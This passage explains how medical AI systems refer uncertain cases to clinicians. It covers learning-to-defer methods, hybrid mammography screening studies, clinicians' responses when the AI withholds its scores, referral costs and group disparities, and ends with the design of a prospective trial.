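Here $c$ is the cost of a referral, as in Chow's rule. If the clinician is always right, the two rules are the same.

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, gave the network one more output, "defer", next to the diagnoses. Their public datasets didn't record several experts' readings of each patient, so they treated the cost of deferring as constant. A training loss of this kind has the form

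$$\text{loss} = -\alpha \log p_y - \log p_{\text{defer}}$$

where $y$ is the correct diagnosis. If the true probability of class $k$ is $q_k$, the expected loss is lowest when $p_k = \alpha q_k/(1+\alpha)$ and $p_{\text{defer}} = 1/(1+\alpha)$. The network then defers whenever the largest $q_k$ is below $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1.25$ this is a threshold of 0.8 on the top probability. Liu and colleagues print $\alpha$ on the other term, but in their results a lower $\alpha$ led to more deferrals, as in the version here. Actual training only approximates the ideal: at $\alpha = 0.8$ the ideal network would defer everyone, and theirs deferred 70% of patients in one task.

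Without information about the clinician's mistakes, learning to defer has no theoretical advantage over a threshold on correct probabilities. In one study, however, it did better than an entropy rule. The researchers trained 50 networks and fed their probabilities, along with two entropy scores, to another network that learned when to defer. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, this network deferred 36% of patients and reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the rest, compared with 0.84 for a single network with no deferral. F1 combines the share of diseased patients found with the share of positive diagnoses that are right. The entropy rule couldn't defer anyone because its score was zero for every X-ray.

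That failure is weak evidence about predictive entropy, because the study never tested the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The rule used the entropy of the 50 networks' votes, and all 50 voted the same way on every X-ray, although their probabilities differed. The alternative score added up $-P \log P$ over the networks, where $P$ is each network's probability of disease, so it rated a probability of 0.05 as about three times as uncertain as one of 0.95. On written hospital records, where the votes did differ, the entropy rule scored about as well as the second network and deferred 51% of patients, compared with 49%.

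Liu and colleagues also report a score for the whole patient group. They assume that the clinician diagnoses every deferred patient correctly, which sets $h_f$ to zero, so the score can't show whether referral helps patients.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed CoDoC, a system that uses records of how clinicians read the same cases as an AI to learn in which ranges of the AI's score the AI has been more reliable than the clinicians. In the other ranges, it defers to the clinicians. Using past mammograms from the United Kingdom, they estimated that CoDoC would reduce false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers.

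### Replaying past screening decisions

Breast screening programmes archive both the images and the radiologists' decisions, so researchers can simulate referral by using the AI's predictions for high-confidence cases and the radiologists' recorded decisions for the rest.

In 2022, Leibig and different colleagues did this with mammograms from the German screening programme. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the two together exceeded the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. By the formulas above, this can happen only if the AI is more accurate than the radiologist on the cases it keeps.

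Verboom and colleagues tested predictive entropy this way in 2025. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, they used 41,469 examinations from 15,522 Dutch women and split them in two to set the thresholds. If the AI was certain, it alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. If not, two radiologists read the mammogram, as they do for every woman in the Netherlands. According to Healthcare in Europe, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the mean probability of cancer in the most suspicious region.

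*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations under hybrid reading, with recall and cancer detection close to those of ordinary double reading. Healthcare in Europe shows the only screen-detected cancer that the AI would have missed under this policy. The data contain 332 screen-detected cancers, and even if the evaluation covered all of them, a single miss is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.4%.

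Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably wouldn't carry over exactly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. The saving in readings and the standard for comparison would both change. More generally, these simulations use decisions that radiologists made without knowing that an AI had been uncertain, so the results hold only if knowing this wouldn't have changed those decisions.

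### What clinicians do when the AI withholds its answer

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three could have caused the failure, and each has its own treatment. An AI scored each condition from 0 to 100.

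Each clinician first treated three patients without the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's scores for six more patients, and 134 to use a version that withheld doubtful scores and showed a message that the model "defers to you". Before starting, the second group had to confirm that a withheld score might point either way and that they should make their own assessment.

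The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld every wrong score and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of the withheld scores. No entropy threshold could do this well, so the experiment shows how clinicians respond to nearly perfect flagging.

On the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time when they saw its score. Withholding the score reversed part of this decline. However, clinicians were then significantly more likely than without any AI to leave patients who needed treatment untreated, especially if they had never used AI in their work. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in this condition.

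The cause is unclear. Despite the instructions, clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was unlikely. Or they may have seen a score for heart failure, thought it explained the patient's breathlessness, and stopped looking for pneumonia. This second problem could not occur in a system that gives a single answer and either shows or withholds all of it.

The study randomised whether scores were shown, so the comparison between showing and withholding them is sound. The comparison with unaided clinicians is weaker because the unaided cases always came first, and practice or fatigue could have affected the later ones. The clinicians also couldn't examine the patients or order further tests, which are common reasons for referral.

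The drop from 62% to 50% matters for how a clinic presents flagged cases. Kompa and colleagues would still show the clinician a flagged answer, with a warning. Seeing wrong scores clearly did harm here, but those scores had no warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would have prevented the harm.

### What a referral costs

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom have a disease, and its network misses 75 of those 500. A clinician takes three minutes to review each case. The clinician detects the disease in 90% of the flagged people who have it and in 94% of all the people who have it, because most cases are easier than the flagged ones.

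| Share referred | Diseased patients referred | Missed by the network | Missed by the clinician | Total missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 hours |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 hours |
| 20% | 160 | 25 | 16 | 41 | 100 hours |
| 100% | 500 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 500 hours |

The first 50 hours of reading prevent 25 missed cases, or one for every 2 hours. The next 50 hours prevent 9, or one for every 5.6 hours. Reading everyone else takes another 400 hours and prevents 11, or one for every 36 hours. The right referral rate depends on what else the clinician could do with those hours. (The example leaves out false alarms, which add costs of their own.)

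The feasibility study *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* found a similar pattern for skipping the mammograms that an AI rated least likely to show cancer. Skipping 17% of the examinations would have excluded 1% of those in which radiologists had correctly found cancer, and skipping 47% would have excluded 7%. Missed cancers would therefore have risen proportionally faster than skipped examinations.

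Savings also depend on how common the disease is. In the policy that Lu and colleagues favour for liver screening, radiologists check every image that the AI classifies as benign or free of lesions, and the AI alone recalls patients whose lesions it classifies as malignant. In their simulation, radiologists read 54.5% fewer images. Sensitivity fell from 99.1% to 95.6%, which the researchers count as noninferior. The AI policy missed about 101 of the 2,289 malignant images in the test, instead of 21, but produced about 154 fewer false alarms among the 1,732 other images.

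Of the test images, 57% were malignant, far more than in any screening programme. The AI working alone recalled 88% of the malignant images and 16% of the non-malignant ones. At these rates, if only 5% of images were malignant, the AI would recall about 20% of all images without a radiologist, instead of 54.5%, and more than three quarters of those recalls would be false alarms.

A full comparison would include treatment and later care. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* does this with a model of how the disease progresses. It favours using AI to support radiologists over using AI alone. AI alone would detect more cancer but cost more. The result depends on the model's assumptions about accuracy, which a trial would have to confirm.

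### Cases that are hard for both

In the example of 10,000 people, the network would have missed 35 of the 100 diseased patients in the most uncertain tenth. If the clinician also missed 35 of them, the clinic would spend 50 hours reading and miss as many cases as it would without referral. If the clinician missed 20, referral would prevent 15 missed cases instead of 25.

Radiologists find some cancers hard to detect. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that for 23% of the cancers found at screening in the Norwegian programme, only one of the two radiologists had marked the mammogram as suspicious. If an AI flags the same mammograms, a single reader will do worse on them than on the average mammogram, so using the reader's average accuracy would exaggerate the benefit of referral.

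For a referred case, a clinic can take a sharper photograph, examine the patient or ask two people to read the case, as in Verboom's policy, instead of just having someone look at the same image again. Each of these takes more than three minutes, so a realistic cost estimate should include the extra work.

The other solution is to refer the cases where the clinician has the greatest advantage over the network, as learning to defer is meant to do. A photograph that neither can diagnose reliably would then stay with the network or go straight to another test. Researchers need several clinicians' independent readings of cases with a confirmed diagnosis to learn where clinicians have the advantage, but Liu and colleagues point out that few public datasets include them.

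### Unequal benefits for different patients

Referral can raise average accuracy but leave some patients with less reliable answers when a network is confidently wrong about one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found this effect in several image and text classifiers, including one for chest X-rays, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*.

Suppose a network learns to recognise a collapsed lung partly by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. It may then confidently declare untreated patients healthy:

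| | Diseased patients without a drain | Everyone else | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Errors before referral | 30 (60%) | 70 (7%) | 100 (10%) |
| Patients referred | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Errors among those referred | 6 | 55 | 61 |
| Errors among the rest | 24 of 35 (69%) | 15 of 815 (2%) | 39 of 850 (5%) |

Referring flagged cases halves the overall error rate, but for untreated patients whom the system doesn't refer, the error rate rises from 60% to 69%. In a simplified model, Jones and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%.

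Referral still reduced the number of unreviewed errors in this group, from 30 to 24. If clinicians do better than the network on the 15 referred patients, the group is better off than with the network alone. But a hospital that sees only the overall figure of 5% might stop having clinicians read the other X-rays. The untreated patients would then be much worse off than under the old system, because they are the ones who most need a diagnosis.

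Jones and colleagues found that referral improved accuracy for every group when the network was similarly accurate across groups before referral. The best remedy is therefore better training, for example with more X-rays of untreated patients. A stricter threshold for the affected group can also help if the hospital can identify its members beforehand. This is possible for groups defined by age or sex, but not for "diseased patients without a drain", because the network is used to detect the disease. The hospital could instead refer everyone without a drain, but this would require many more readings.

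Few of the referral studies can check for such gaps. The brain scans Sharma used come with no information about age, sex or hospital, and he acknowledges that this affects every figure he reports.

### A trial that would measure the benefit to patients

In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (2022), Loftus, Shickel and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of uncertainty estimates in medicine. The main results they list are measures of prediction, such as accuracy, and none is a patient outcome. They had hoped to summarise evidence that the estimates help patients and clinicians trust a network, but found little. They didn't count how many of the studies were retrospective. In a neighbouring field, all 15 studies in the meta-analysis *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT* were retrospective, and none tested a network in a working clinic.

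Verboom told RSNA News' *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* that the next step should ideally be a prospective trial. In a convincing trial, researchers would fix the network, score and threshold before randomly assigning patients to ordinary care or to referral by uncertainty. They would follow everyone, including patients the system cleared without review, because disease missed in that group would otherwise stay hidden. They would report missed disease, unnecessary procedures and clinicians' total working time for each patient group.

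A third arm, in which clinicians saw the flagged answers with a warning, would show whether withholding them is better. Researchers could first test this more cheaply with written cases, as Jabbour and colleagues did, but using a real entropy score to select which answers to withhold.

The trial would have to be large because missed cancers are rare. The Dutch data included 34 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, or about 0.8 per 1,000 examinations. Ruling out a 50% increase in that rate, with 95% confidence and 80% power, would take about 60,000 women in each arm. Ruling out a 25% increase would take about 240,000.

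Trials of the smaller size are feasible. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women and used an AI's estimate of cancer risk to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram. In its first results, from 2023, this approach needed 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test whether an AI can safely clear women by itself when its uncertainty is low.

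Even a trial of this size couldn't establish which uncertainty score is best. Two good scores would flag mostly the same women, so any difference in missed cancers would be far too small to detect. Researchers would have to choose a score beforehand by comparing scores on stored cases, then use the trial to test whether referral itself helps.
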